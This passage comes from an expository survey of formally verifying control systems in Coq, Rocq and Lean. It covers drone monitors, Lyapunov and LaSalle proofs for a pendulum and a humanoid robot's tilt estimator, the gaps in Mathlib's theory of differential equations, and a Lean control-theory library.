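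In dL, rules for differential equations are axioms. Malecha and colleagues instead defined continuous motion with Coq's theory of real analysis and proved a version of differential induction. Several of their early versions were unsound, and they found out only when they tried to finish the proof.

They also proved theorems for combining monitors. Reflection turns a speed limit in one direction into one in the opposite direction, and several monitors together can keep the quadcopter inside a box. Boxes can be combined into any "pixelised" shape, such as one that keeps the quadcopter at least 10 feet from its pilot. *Foundational Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, VeriDrone's list of papers, reports that verified controllers have flown a real quadcopter.

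The VeriDrone group also worked on stability. In 2016, Matthew Chan, Daniel Ricketts, Sorin Lerner and Gregory Malecha used a Lyapunov function to prove a particular system stable, but according to Cohen and Rouhling, they had no general stability theorem. Affeldt and colleagues credit Ricketts, Malecha and Lerner with a version of Lyapunov's theorem in temporal logic from the same year.

The definition of stability in the VeriDrone overview is weaker than the usual one. It requires a constant α > 0 with □(|x| ≤ α|x₀|), where x₀ is the starting value, but α may be different for each run. For example, a solution of x' = x − x³ that starts at 0.001 moves away from 0 and approaches 1, so the equilibrium at 0 is unstable. Yet α = 1,000 satisfies the formula for that run, and every other run also has an α that satisfies it. Requiring the same α for all runs would rule this example out.

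VeriDrone can also place C-like code inside the temporal model, so that a proof covers the program as well as an idealised controller. Arithmetic is again the weak point, because Coq's own procedures can be slow or incomplete. The group therefore wrote a plugin that calls outside solvers such as Z3, but Coq does not check their answers.

### Libraries that did not fit together

Rouhling assumed the conclusions of the Picard–Lindelöf theorem. Evgeny Makarov and Bas Spitters had already published a Coq proof of the theorem in 2013, but it used a different formalization of the real numbers from the one Rouhling used.

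| Coq library | What it offered | Obstacle for the pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| CoRN | Constructive real numbers and Picard–Lindelöf | Its real numbers were not those of Coquelicot |
| Coquelicot | Limits, derivatives and integrals | No Picard–Lindelöf, little about vectors |
| Mathematical Components | Algebra, vectors and matrices | Its algebraic structures were not those of Coquelicot |
| Daniel Schepler's topology library | General theorems on compactness | Its basic definitions did not match Coquelicot's |

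In constructive mathematics, a proof that something exists must provide a way to compute it. ROSCoq, a Coq framework for robots, uses CoRN's constructive real numbers, so it can run the programs that it verifies. Coquelicot extends Coq's standard real numbers, which rest on classical axioms and don't support such computation. Boldo, Lelay and Melquiond say in *Library Coquelicot.Coquelicot* that its aim is ease of use. The two kinds of real number are separate types in Coq, so moving a theorem from one to the other requires proving a translation, a step that a mathematician working on paper would hardly mention.

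Coquelicot and Mathematical Components were not directly compatible. Both define abelian groups, for example, but Coq does not recognise the two definitions as the same. Rouhling took his vectors from Mathematical Components and wrote about 500 lines to make Coquelicot's theorems apply to them. He also had to re-prove library lemmas about the maximum of a list, because the originals require a neutral element, a number that never changes the result, and the maximum of real numbers has none. Zero works for lengths, which are never negative, but the library had no type of nonnegative numbers.

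To show that K is compact, Rouhling proved Tychonoff's theorem, a general result about products of compact spaces. Schepler's library already contained a proof, but in a form that Rouhling couldn't use.

Most of Cohen and Rouhling's Coq code is background mathematics. LaSalle's principle took about 1,250 lines, of which only 250 are about limit sets and the principle itself. The pendulum added about 2,500, of which 1,000 define the system and prove the result.

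This experience led to a new library, MathComp-Analysis, which Rouhling developed with four others. His doctoral thesis, *Outils pour la Formalisation en Analyse Classique* (Rouhling, 2019), treats the pendulum as a test of Coq's tools for analysis and then presents the library as a replacement. Affeldt, Cohen and colleagues explain in *Classical Analysis with Coq* that they adapted much of Coquelicot's hierarchy to Mathematical Components and took most of the new library's results on limits and continuity from Coquelicot. Rouhling reports in his slides, *Formal Proofs for Control and Robotics* (Rouhling, 2018), that he and Cohen had to do the proofs twice, once in each library. The existence and continuity theorems were missing until Affeldt and colleagues supplied them in 2026 for a robot's tilt estimator.

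## A humanoid robot's tilt estimator in Rocq

A falling humanoid robot can hurt people. HRP-5P, a Japanese research robot, is 182 cm tall and weighs 101 kg. To keep its balance, such a robot needs an accurate estimate of its tilt, meaning the direction of the vertical relative to its body. Affeldt and colleagues proved in Rocq that the error of one tilt estimator always converges to one of two values. For the proof, they built the missing theory of differential equations on top of MathComp-Analysis. They were motivated partly by the safety standards still being developed for mobile robots, which they expect to include formal proofs, as the Common Criteria for IT security do.

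### Telling gravity from acceleration

The robot carries a gyroscope, which measures how fast it is turning, and an accelerometer. The accelerometer's reading is the robot's acceleration plus an upward vector of length g₀ = 9.8 m/s² that comes from gravity. When the robot stands still, the reading points straight up. If an upright robot accelerates forwards at 2 m/s², the reading tilts forward by 11.5 degrees relative to the robot's body, just as it would if the robot were standing still and leaning back by 11.5 degrees. Benallegue, Cisneros and colleagues (2020), in *Lyapunov-stable orientation estimator for humanoid robots*, point out that even perfect signals from these two sensors aren't enough to separate gravity from acceleration.

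A velocity measurement resolves the ambiguity because it shows how much of the reading is real acceleration. Most humanoid robots have no velocity sensor, so Benallegue and colleagues calculate the velocity using the foot on the ground as a reference point. Joint sensors give the accelerometer's position relative to the foot, and the gyroscope gives the rate of rotation. If a robot with locked joints tips about its foot at 0.5 radians per second, an accelerometer 1 m from the foot moves at 0.5 m/s. During a step, their method moves the reference point smoothly from one foot to the other, since a sudden switch would make the calculated velocity jump.

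### The estimator

Let v be the accelerometer's velocity and d the upward unit vector, both relative to the robot's body. Let ω be the angular velocity and m the accelerometer's reading. Benallegue, Benallegue and colleagues (2020), in *Velocity-aided IMU-based Attitude Estimation*, designed an estimator with a velocity estimate v̂ and two estimates of d, called p and q:

v̂' = −ω × v̂ + m − g₀p, where p = (α₁/g₀)(v̂ − v)

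q' = −ω × q + γ(q × p) × q

Here × is the cross product of two vectors, which is perpendicular to both. The terms with ω account for the robot's turning, and the designer chooses the positive constants α₁ and γ.

The estimate p works like a spring balance. Because m includes gravity, v̂ would keep increasing upwards at 9.8 m/s² without the term −g₀p, which pulls it back towards the measured velocity. The two effects balance when v̂ exceeds v by g₀/α₁ in the upward direction. With α₁ = 28, a value from Benallegue and colleagues' simulations, the excess is 0.35 m/s. Multiplying it by α₁/g₀ gives a vector of length 1.

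While p is settling, it can have any length, including zero, where it has no direction. The estimate q avoids this problem because its length is always 1. It turns towards p at a rate set by γ. Noise also affects q less. In simulations of a version with an extra filtering stage, Benallegue and colleagues found an average error of 2.5 degrees for q and 4.3 degrees for p.

### The error equations

Let z₁ = d − p and z₂ = d − q be the errors of the two estimates, converted to coordinates fixed to the ground, and let e be the upward unit vector in those coordinates. Then

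z₁' = −α₁z₁

z₂' = γ(e − z₂) × ((e − z₂) × (z₂ − z₁)).

The conversion cancels the robot's own rotation, so the same equations hold whether the robot is standing, walking or falling. Affeldt and colleagues derive these equations in Rocq from the physical model, for any differentiable rotation. A mistake in the derivation would make the stability proof irrelevant to the robot, as the sign error in the KeYmaera X tutorial did for the inverted pendulum.

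The vector e − z₂ is q in ground coordinates, so it should have length 1. Υ₁ is the set of all states (z₁, z₂) where it has that length. This set is invariant because z₂' is perpendicular to e − z₂, so the vector's length stays constant. Υ₁ contains exactly two equilibria. At (0, 0) both estimates are correct. At (0, 2e) p is correct but q points straight down.

Once z₁ has decayed, the angle θ between q and the true vertical follows θ' = −γ sin θ. With γ = 20, an error of 90 degrees shrinks to 1 degree in 0.24 seconds and an error of 179 degrees in 0.47 seconds, but an error of exactly 180 degrees never shrinks.

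Affeldt and colleagues prove that Υ₁ is invariant, that (0, 0) is Lyapunov stable, and that every solution starting in Υ₁ converges to one of the two equilibria. Benallegue and colleagues prove the convergence in a few lines, but they assume without proof that solutions exist for all time.

### Local existence by a fixed point

Consider an equation x' = φ(t, x) on a time interval from a to b, with starting state u₀. Integrating both sides shows that a function f is a solution exactly when

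f(t) = u₀ + ∫ₐᵗ φ(s, f(s)) ds.

The right-hand side is the Picard operator, which turns one function into another. A solution is a fixed point, meaning a function that the operator leaves unchanged. For x' = x with x(0) = 1, applying the operator repeatedly, starting from the constant function 1, gives 1 + t, then 1 + t + t²/2, and so on, approaching the solution e^t.

Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one fixed point if the operator reduces the distance between any two functions by at least a fixed factor. The distance here is the largest gap between the functions on the interval. On an interval of length δ, the operator multiplies this distance by at most kδ, where k is the Lipschitz constant, so δ has to be small. Affeldt and colleagues use the length

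min{b − a, r/(kr + h), ρ/k},

where r is the radius of the ball on which the Lipschitz condition holds, h is the largest value of |φ(t, u₀)|, and ρ is any positive number below 1. The term r/(kr + h) keeps the solution inside the ball, and ρ/k makes the operator shrink distances.

MathComp-Analysis already had Banach's theorem, which requires that only identical objects are at distance zero. But the library's functions take every real number as input, so two functions that agree from a to b and differ elsewhere are at distance zero without being identical. One remedy would be to use functions defined only from a to b, but then somebody would have to adapt the library's theorems about derivatives and integrals, which are mostly about functions on the whole line.

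Affeldt and colleagues instead use a quotient type, which treats all functions that agree from a to b as a single object. Rocq lacks Lean's built-in quotient types and the axiom that comes with them, so the Mathematical Components library builds quotients from ordinary definitions. *Library mathcomp.ssreflect.generic_quotient* describes one operation that takes each element to its class and another that picks a representative from each class. Affeldt and colleagues can then apply Banach's theorem to the classes and the existing calculus to the representatives.

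Uniqueness needs a further argument because Banach's theorem gives it only among functions that stay in the ball, and another solution might leave it. Any two solutions from u₀ stay in the ball for a short time because they are continuous, so they agree during that time. If the latest time up to which they agree came before the end of the interval, the same argument would extend the agreement past it, which is a contradiction.

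Another gap appears when a solution should run both forwards and backwards from its starting time. A forward solution can be glued to a backward one, but the theorem for each half does not establish the derivative at the join. Affeldt and colleagues therefore restart the equation slightly before the join and prove that the glued function satisfies the integral equation over the whole interval.

### Continuing the solution for all time

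The equation for z₂' contains products of three unknowns, so no single Lipschitz constant works for all states. Affeldt and colleagues therefore use the other condition for global existence from the first section, compactness. They assume that φ is continuous in time and locally Lipschitz, and that some compact set K contains every solution from u₀ for as long as that solution exists. By the theorem, the solution then exists for all time.

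To prove it, let T be the least upper bound of the times up to which a solution exists. Solutions on different intervals agree wherever they overlap, so together they form one solution up to T. Suppose T is finite. The solution stays in K, where its speed is bounded, so it converges to a state as time approaches T. The local theorem gives a solution starting from that state, which extends the old one past T and contradicts the choice of T.

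For the tilt estimator, K is the part of Υ₁ where a Lyapunov function V₁ is at most its starting value. V₁ can't increase on any interval where a solution exists, so the solution stays in K and therefore exists for all future time. The argument isn't circular, because the hypothesis about K only concerns intervals on which a solution is already known to exist.

Affeldt and colleagues say that their results on differential equations are not fundamentally new compared with those in Isabelle. Immler's Isabelle library already included local and global existence theorems, while Mathlib's *Picard-Lindelöf (Cauchy-Lipschitz) Theorem* covers only local existence.

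### Solutions from nearby starting states

LaSalle's principle also requires the state at any fixed time to depend continuously on the starting state. Suppose y and z are solutions that start from u₀ and v₀ at time a, and both stay in a ball where φ has Lipschitz constant k. Affeldt and colleagues prove that

|y(t) − z(t)| ≤ |u₀ − v₀|e^(k(t−a)).

Immler's bound has K + 1 in the exponent, where the new bound has k. For the same Lipschitz constant, the new bound is about 22,000 times smaller after 10 units of time.

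### Stability among admissible states

Affeldt and colleagues define Lyapunov stability relative to a set of admissible starting states, which they call Init. Only solutions that start in Init have to stay close to the equilibrium.

Their version of Lyapunov's theorem assumes a differentiable function V that is zero at x and positive elsewhere in an open set around x. If V never increases along solutions that start in Init, then x is stable. This is the single general theorem that dL can't express. The proof is similar to Tan and Platzer's, but it uses a general theorem to show that V has a minimum on a sphere. The library had that theorem for functions of one real number, and Affeldt and colleagues extended it to functions of vectors.

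Restricting the starting states makes sense for the tilt estimator because the equations have many meaningless equilibria outside Υ₁. Every state with z₁ = 0 and z₂ a multiple of e is an equilibrium, but q has the wrong length in all but two of them.

The strength of a stability result depends on what Init contains. If Init contained only the upside-down equilibrium, that equilibrium would count as stable, because the only solution to consider stays there forever. The tilt theorem avoids this weakness because it holds for every Init that contains (0, 0) and lies within Υ₁, including Υ₁ itself.

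### The Lyapunov function

The function comes from Benallegue and colleagues:

V₁ = |z₁|²/(2α₁) + |z₂|²/(2γ).

Let w = e × z₂, whose length is sin θ. Differentiating V₁ along the error equations gives

V₁' = −|z₁|² − |w|² + w · ((e − z₂) × z₁).

Since e − z₂ has length 1 in Υ₁, the last term is at most |z₁||w|. Therefore

V₁' ≤ −(|z₁|² − |z₁||w| + |w|²) = −((|z₁| − |w|/2)² + ¾|w|²) ≤ 0.

The expression in the middle is a quadratic form in |z₁| and |w|, with a matrix whose rows are (1, −½) and (−½, 1). Affeldt and colleagues prove that this form is positive unless both lengths are zero. It differs from W, the function used to prove the damped oscillator stable, only in the sign of the cross term.

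The derivative, the bound and the last step take about 130 lines of proof script, and Rocq's kernel checks all of it without an outside solver.

The bound also shows that V₁' can be zero only when z₁ and w are both zero. In that case z₂ is parallel to e, and the only such states in Υ₁ are the two equilibria.

### From cluster points to convergence

Affeldt and colleagues reuse Cohen and Rouhling's proof of LaSalle's principle. That proof had to assume some facts about solutions, which Affeldt and colleagues prove for the tilt equations. They also had to prove that the solution has the right derivative at time zero, so that it joins smoothly with the artificial values the older library uses at negative times.

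The principle shows that every cluster point of a solution, meaning every member of its limit set, is one of the two equilibria. This doesn't yet prove convergence, because a solution might travel back and forth between them forever.

If both points were cluster points, the solution would cross the space between them infinitely often. Since K is compact, these crossings would accumulate at a third cluster point, which doesn't exist. In general, the cluster points of a continuous solution in a compact set form a connected set. Two separate points don't form a connected set, so at most one of them can be a cluster point. Compactness guarantees at least one, so the solution has exactly one cluster point and converges to it.

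V₁ would also show that the set of cluster points can't contain both equilibria, because it is constant on that set but equals 0 at the correct equilibrium and 2/γ at the upside-down one. The connectedness lemma is more widely useful because it also covers equilibria where the function takes equal values.

### Ten thousand lines

The development has 9,997 lines, not counting the 517 lines of the LaSalle file that Affeldt and colleagues adapted:

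| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Differential equations, including vector integrals and the inequality behind continuous dependence | 5,534 |
| Additions to existing libraries for analysis and robotics | 1,392 |
| Stability theory, including Lyapunov's theorem | 920 |
| Physical model of the estimator and its Lyapunov stability | 1,278 |
| Convergence of the estimator | 873 |

Just over a fifth of the code is about the tilt estimator. Most of the rest is general mathematics that others can reuse to verify robots in Rocq. The quotient of continuous functions takes 788 lines. The robotics additions extend Robot-Rocq, a library of three-dimensional geometry whose Rocq package page still describes it as experimental.

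### The upside-down estimate

The theorem checked in Rocq does not rule out the estimate ending up upside down. Benallegue and colleagues' full theorem is that the correct equilibrium is almost globally asymptotically stable, meaning that it is Lyapunov stable and that solutions converge to it from an open, dense set of starting states. Affeldt and colleagues have not yet proved this in Rocq.

The argument on paper approximates the equations near the upside-down equilibrium by linear ones. If q points at a small angle from straight down, that angle grows at a rate of γ times itself, so the estimate moves away from the equilibrium. Only a three-dimensional set of starting states in the five-dimensional Υ₁ leads to that equilibrium. A formal proof needs theorems about linearisation and unstable manifolds, which Affeldt and colleagues leave to future work.

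A weaker guarantee follows easily from the facts that Affeldt and colleagues have checked. As Benallegue and colleagues observe, a solution that starts with V₁ below 2/γ must converge to the correct equilibrium, because V₁ never increases and so can't reach 2/γ, its value at the other equilibrium. If v̂ starts at the measured velocity, as in their simulations, then p starts at zero, and with α₁ = 28 and γ = 20 the guarantee covers every initial tilt error below 130 degrees.

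The simulations also included the worst case, in which q started upside down. With perfect measurements, q stayed there while p converged. Sensor noise moved it away immediately, and in most of the designs that Benallegue and colleagues compared, the estimate then converged in less than half a second.

The Rocq proof also does not cover the speed of convergence. On paper, the designer can choose α₁ and γ to make convergence exponential at any desired rate, from any compact set of starting states that excludes the upside-down equilibrium. The checked theorem contains no rate, so it would still hold for an estimator that took an hour to converge, which is too slow to help a falling robot.

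### Sensors and software

The error equations assume perfect measurements, and the velocity calculation assumes that the foot doesn't slip. If the robot isn't rotating and its foot starts to slide with an acceleration of 1 m/s², the calculated velocity doesn't reflect this acceleration, and the estimator treats it as part of gravity. The tilt estimate then settles about 6 degrees from the true tilt. In a simulation by Benallegue and colleagues, a push made a two-legged robot rock on slightly soft ground, and the estimation error rose because the contact point was no longer fixed.

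Benallegue and colleagues implemented a closely related estimator in C++, with one more state variable than the verified one, and used it on two real robots, HRP-5P and HRP-2KAI. Both robots leaned forward by 25 degrees and straightened up within two seconds, and both walked without falling. The experiments included no independent measurement of the robots' true tilt to compare with the estimate.

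This related estimator has a different Lyapunov function, V, and its paper proof has a gap that a proof assistant would have caught. The proof states that a certain matrix is positive definite, but this is true only if g₀ is greater than 1. That condition holds in metres and seconds but fails in kilometres and seconds. The estimator's behaviour can't depend on the choice of units, and giving the terms in V different weights repairs the proof.

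A program also updates its estimate in steps, whereas the theorem is about continuous time. Steps that are too long make the error grow, as with the sampled controller in the previous section. For α₁ = 28 and the simplest kind of update, the limit is about 0.07 seconds. Robots normally update much faster. For example, another group's estimator on the two-legged robot Cassie runs 2,000 times a second. A proof about the program itself would still have to include the step length, the rounding errors and the C++ code.

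## What Mathlib has and lacks for dynamical systems

Mathlib is one of the largest libraries of computer-checked mathematics, but it doesn't include Lyapunov's stability theorem or define hybrid systems or controllers. *Formalization of Non-Archimedean Functional Analysis 1* (Yuan, 2026) reports that Mathlib had 133,810 definitions and 281,979 theorems from 772 contributors in July 2026. When Hoang asked about Lyapunov's theorem on Lean's public chat in 2024 (*Formalization of Lyapunov's second method for stability*), another user was "pretty sure" that Mathlib didn't have it. Two years later, Doll and Shames described their separate library as, to their knowledge, the first formalization of stability theory in Lean.

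Mathlib has much of the underlying mathematics. This inventory is from mid-2026, and contributors change the library every day.

### Solutions on a short interval

A stability proof needs a solution to talk about. For an equation x' = f(t, x), Mathlib has a version of the Picard–Lindelöf theorem with four hypotheses about a time interval and a closed ball of radius a around a state x₀:

1. On the ball, f is Lipschitz in x with constant K.
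2. f is continuous in t.
3. The speed |f| is at most L on the ball.
4. L·T ≤ a − r, where T is the longest time from the starting moment to either end of the interval.

Every starting state within r of x₀ then has a solution on the whole interval. A solution that starts there and moves at speed L or less can't leave the ball in time T. *Integral Curves and Flows on Banach Manifolds in Lean* (Yin and Kudryashov, 2026) explains that r lets a user check one set of constants for a whole neighbourhood of starting states. Together the solutions form a local flow, and Mathlib's *Existence and uniqueness of solutions to ODEs* (June 2026) adds that this flow depends continuously on the starting state.

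For x' = 1 + x² starting at 0, a ball of radius 1 gives L = 2 and T = 0.5. The Rocq theorem gave T = 0.35, because it estimates the speed from the Lipschitz constant.

Like the Rocq proof, this one finds a fixed point of the Picard operator, but it uses functions defined only on the interval, which Affeldt and colleagues had decided against. When Yin and Kudryashov need a function on the whole line, they extend it by holding its end values constant. One application of the operator may not bring two functions closer together, but n applications multiply their distance by at most (KT)ⁿ/n!, which eventually drops below 1. If KT = 3, this first happens at n = 7.

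Yin and Kudryashov also proved existence and uniqueness on manifolds, which are curved spaces such as the circle of a pendulum's possible angles. They know of no earlier formalization in any proof assistant. This is harder to formalize in Isabelle because its type system can't give each point its own space of possible velocities. The development is about 2,500 lines long. By February 2026, parts of it were in Mathlib and others were awaiting review.

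### Comparing two solutions

Mathlib proves uniqueness with Grönwall's inequality. Suppose two curves start δ apart and each satisfies the equation only approximately, with errors in the rate of change that add up to at most ε. If K > 0 is the Lipschitz constant, the distance between them after time t is at most

δe^(Kt) + (ε/K)(e^(Kt) − 1).

When δ = ε = 0, the bound is zero, so two exact solutions from the same state are equal. This argument uses no integrals or fixed points, so it applies regardless of how existence was proved.

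In control, ε can stand for model error. Suppose the model of the damped oscillator gets the rates of change wrong by up to 0.01. K is about 1.62, so the predicted state is off by at most 0.025 after one unit of time. After ten units, the bound grows to about 66,000, too large to be useful. Grönwall's inequality therefore suits proofs about short periods, such as the time between two runs of a controller.

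### Flows, invariant sets and limit sets

Mathlib's *Flows and invariant sets* defines a flow as a continuous function φ(t, x) where moving for time s and then time t gives the same result as moving for time s + t. Time can be discrete or continuous, so the definition covers both a digital filter and a swinging pendulum.

A hybrid system usually doesn't fit Mathlib's definition of a flow φ. When the thermostat switches the radiator on, part of the state jumps, so φ isn't continuous in time. In Lygeros's looser thermostat, several trajectories start from the same state, so φ isn't a function. The equation x' = 1 + x² doesn't give a flow either, because its solutions blow up in finite time and φ must have a value at every time.

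Mathlib has two notions of invariant set. A set is *invariant* if φ(t, x) stays in it for every t, including negative t when time ranges over the real numbers, and *forward invariant* if this holds for t ≥ 0. A safety proof normally needs the weaker property, forward invariance. For the oscillator, the disc x² + v² ≤ r² is forward invariant but not invariant, because running the motion backwards adds energy.

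Mathlib also has the limit set in LaSalle's principle, under the name ω-limit. Mathlib's *ω-limits* defines it for any function φ of time and state, whether or not φ is a flow. Mathlib proves that if the states reached after some time all lie in a compact set, then the ω-limit is nonempty and the solution eventually enters every open neighbourhood of it and stays there. This is the last step of Cohen and Rouhling's proof of LaSalle's principle, but Mathlib lacks the steps about V.

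### Solutions for all time

Doll and Shames say that a complete proof of the stability of an equilibrium is impossible for now because Mathlib has no global existence results for differential equations. By "complete" they mean without "sorry", a Lean keyword that closes any goal without a proof. Lean warns when a proof uses "sorry", and Mejari and colleagues point out that the command that lists a theorem's axioms also reveals it.

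A definition of stability that leaves out global existence can count an unstable equilibrium as stable. Suppose the definition requires only that every solution on [0, ∞) that starts near the equilibrium stays near it. For x' = x³, every solution except x = 0 goes to infinity in finite time, so x = 0 is the only solution on [0, ∞) and the equilibrium at 0 satisfies the definition.

The gap is smaller than Doll and Shames suggest. Mathlib has a module called *Uniform time lemma for the global existence of integral curves*. Yin (2026) gives the main theorem in the talk *ODE to Joy*: if every state has a solution on (−ε, ε) for the same ε > 0, then every state has a solution for all time.

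Linear systems satisfy this condition. If x' = Ax and A stretches vectors by a factor of at most c, then the speed in the ball of radius |x₀| around a nonzero starting state x₀ is at most 2c|x₀|. The local theorem therefore allows T = 1/(2c), which doesn't depend on x₀. For the oscillator, T is about 0.31. Global existence for linear systems thus follows from two theorems already in Mathlib.

The lemma doesn't apply directly to x' = −x³, a stable equation that also caused trouble in Coq. Its solutions exist for all future time, but a solution starting at x = 10 extends only 0.005 time units into the past, and one starting at a larger x extends even less.

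One can work around this if f is continuously differentiable, V' ≤ 0 everywhere and the set K where V ≤ c is compact. The method is to multiply f by a smooth, nonnegative function that is 1 on K and 0 far away. The modified equation has bounded speed and meets the lemma's condition, so its solutions exist for all time. V still never increases along them, so a solution that starts in K stays in K, where the modified equation is the same as the original.

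Mathlib doesn't contain Affeldt and colleagues' theorem about solutions that stay in a compact set, so every user would have to repeat this argument. In September 2026, they too reported finding only the local theorem in Mathlib. Yin and Kudryashov have a global theorem for compact manifolds. It covers a pendulum's angle but not its angle and speed together, because the speed has no upper limit.

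### Eigenvalues and the matrix exponential

In March 2023, Parivash (2023) asked on the Lean chat how to prove stability for two chemical concentrations:

x' = 16y − x² − xy − 1.5x,  y' = x² − 8y.

A control engineer would approximate the equations near each equilibrium by a linear system x' = Ax and look at the eigenvalues of A. If they all have negative real parts, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, and if any has a positive real part, it is unstable.

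| Equilibrium (x, y) | Eigenvalues | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1.5 and −8 | stable |
| (2, 0.5) | 0.55 and −14.55 | unstable |
| (6, 4.5) | −0.96 and −25.04 | stable |

Parivash had said that there were two stable points, and this agrees.

Mathlib has eigenvalues, the matrix exponential e^(tA) and its derivative, which is enough to prove that e^(tA)x₀ solves x' = Ax. It lacks the theorem that e^(tA) tends to zero as t → ∞ when every eigenvalue of A has negative real part. It also lacks the theorem that uses this result to prove that a nonlinear system is locally stable when its linearization is x' = Ax.

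Yin is working on a proof that the flow of a k-times differentiable equation is itself k times differentiable in the starting state, which is useful for studying how a small disturbance grows. In May 2026 the rest of the proof still needed a theory of linear differential equations. Yin's wish list also included "concrete ODE problems" and higher-order equations. For now, a user has to rewrite an equation for acceleration as two first-order ones.

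### Signals and inputs that jump

Control engineers often treat a system as a map from an input signal to an output signal and ask how much it can amplify the input. They measure the size of a signal u with an Lᵖ norm. For p = 2 the norm is the square root of ∫|u(t)|² dt, so its square is a kind of total energy.

Mathlib has measure theory, integration and Lᵖ spaces. An element of its Lᵖ space is a class of functions that agree except on a set of measure zero, so a signal that is 5 at noon and 0 at every other moment is the same element as the zero signal. As a result, Lean can't treat the value of f + g at a given moment as the sum of the values of f and g there, and its algebra tactics stop working. Doll and Shames therefore use ordinary functions and add the hypothesis that the norm is finite.

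They also had to define *local* Lᵖ signals, whose norm is finite over every bounded time interval. A constant input of 1 is a local Lᵖ signal, although its energy over all time is infinite.

For an equation with an input, such as x' = −x + u(t), the Picard–Lindelöf theorem requires u to be continuous. If u comes from a digital controller and jumps every tenth of a second, one can apply the theorem between jumps and join the solutions. But a general Lᵖ signal may not be continuous on any interval. Carathéodory's existence theorem covers such signals, giving a solution that satisfies the equation at almost every time. Doll and Shames call this theorem crucial for deriving an input-output map from a state model and report that Mathlib doesn't have it.

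Mathlib also lacked Peano's theorem, which gives a local solution to an ODE whose right-hand side is continuous, when *Peano existence theorem for ODEs* was written for lean-eval, a benchmark for AI provers. Mathlib did have the main ingredient, the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem. Lean-eval's *Poincaré–Bendixson theorem* uses Mathlib's integral curves to state a result that has been available in Isabelle since 2020.

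AI provers may fill such gaps quickly. By September 2026 Axiom Prover had solved 264 problems on lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*. But a theorem proved for a benchmark enters Mathlib, where other proofs can use it, only after somebody submits it in a suitably general form and it passes review.

The comparison with Isabelle shows how little the size of a library says about its coverage:

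| Result about differential equations | Isabelle | Mathlib, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Local existence and uniqueness | yes | yes |
| Existence for all time | yes | special cases |
| Flow differentiable in the starting state | yes | in progress |
| Poincaré–Bendixson theorem | yes | no |
| Infinite-dimensional state spaces | no | yes |
| Solutions on manifolds | no | yes |

Mathlib's contributors have mostly aimed for generality, whereas a braking car needs only finitely many dimensions but has to keep going for ever.

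### Ljung's lemma

Mathlib does better on system identification, the part of control theory that estimates models from measured data. The textbook lemma that Mejari and colleagues made precise, mentioned in the first section, is Lemma 3.1 of Lennart Ljung's book on the subject. It starts with white noise e(t), independent random values with mean zero and a fixed variance λ. A filter turns e(t) into a disturbance v(t), a weighted sum of present and past noise. The lemma gives conditions under which a second filter recovers e from v.

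Their counterexample uses the filter v(t) = e(t) − ½e(t − 1), whose inverse should be

e(t) = v(t) + ½v(t − 1) + ¼v(t − 2) + …

If e(t) = 2^(−t), which doubles with each step into the past, then ½e(t − 1) equals e(t), so v is zero at all times. The inverse filter then returns zero, but e(0) = 1.

Ljung's proof substitutes the formula for v into the inverse filter, which gives an infinite sum of infinite sums, and then regroups the terms by how far back the noise lies. At t = 0 every term in the example is 1 or −1. The original order gives

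(1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … = 0,

and the regrouped order gives

1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … = 1.

Regrouping is safe if the absolute values of all the terms have a finite sum. Bounded noise always meets this condition, so the lemma holds for every bounded noise sequence. White noise can be unbounded, but the expected absolute value of e(t) is at most √λ, so in the example the expected sum of the absolute values is at most 3√λ. Because this expectation is finite, the sum is finite with probability one, and the lemma therefore holds with probability one.

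Mejari and colleagues admit that one would hardly call 2^(−t) noise. The distinction still matters for safety because a lemma that holds only with probability one can't prove a claim about every possible disturbance, unless the noise is bounded.

In *existence of local flows*, Yin (2025) also reported finding many errors in a textbook while formalizing differential equations for Mathlib.

Mathlib already had the measure theory behind the repair, but Mejari and colleagues had to define signals and model structures themselves. They offer these definitions as a template. As an example, they prove that the predictions of a standard model determine its weights. The model predicts the next output from weighted past inputs and outputs. To isolate a weight, they feed in a signal that is 1 at a single moment and 0 otherwise.

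The paper also mentions two small collections of control proofs in Lean: LeanForControl, by Gokhale and Bullo, and Control Theory in Lean, by Forgione, who is one of the paper's authors.

### Division by zero

Mejari and colleagues show a case where Lean's convention that y/0 = 0 does no harm. If y = φθ, with φ and y known, the obvious estimate of θ is y/φ. When φ = 0, this formula gives 0 whatever θ is, so the estimate can be wrong, and Lean won't accept a proof that it is exact until the user adds the hypothesis φ ≠ 0.

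Division by zero is dangerous when it makes a specification true. Suppose we define a car as safe if its stopping distance, v²/(2b), is at most the distance to the obstacle. For a car with no brakes, b is 0, and Lean evaluates division by zero as 0. The car's stopping distance is then 0, so it counts as safe even at 20 m/s and one metre from a wall. The braking proof uses v² ≤ 2b(m − x), which has no division and is correctly false for this car, since 400 is not at most 0.

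Derivatives have a similar convention, and it matters more for hybrid systems. Mathlib's derivative function returns 0 wherever a function isn't differentiable. If the energy V is constant except for a jump from 1 to 5 when a controller switches, this "derivative" is 0 everywhere, including at the jump. A system could therefore gain energy at every switch and still satisfy a specification that requires only a nonpositive derivative. Mathlib's definition of an integral curve avoids the problem by requiring that the derivative exist and have the stated value.

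## A control-theory library built on Mathlib

Moritz Doll and Iman Shames, at the University of Melbourne, published a Lean library in July 2026 that supplies some of the control theory missing from Mathlib. Its two main results are a version of Lyapunov's stability theorem and the small-gain theorem, which gives a condition under which two systems connected in a loop can't amplify signals without limit. The Lyapunov theorem applies to continuous, discrete and hybrid systems, as Doll and Shames say, but in a narrower sense than the earlier sections might suggest.

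### Neighbourhoods instead of epsilon and delta

The library defines stability with filters. A filter is a nonempty collection of sets. If a set belongs to it, so does every set that contains that set, and if two sets belong to it, so does their intersection. These filters are unrelated to the noise filters in Ljung's lemma. The *neighbourhood filter* of a state x₀ consists of all sets that contain some ball around x₀, however small.

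Let Φ(t, x) be the state at time t of the motion that starts at x. The state x₀ is stable if every neighbourhood U of x₀ contains a neighbourhood S of x₀ such that every motion starting in S stays in U.

This is equivalent to the usual ε-δ definition. If U is the ball of radius ε, then S contains a ball of some radius δ. Conversely, any U contains a ball of some radius ε, and the ball of radius δ for that ε can serve as S.

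The new wording doesn't mention distance or any particular kind of time. If K is a set of states, such as the cycle a walking robot repeats, "neighbourhood of K" can replace "neighbourhood of x₀" throughout. Time can run through the real numbers, as for a pendulum, or the whole numbers, as for a program that updates once per step. Doll and Shames can therefore use one theorem to cover cases for which a textbook might prove four.

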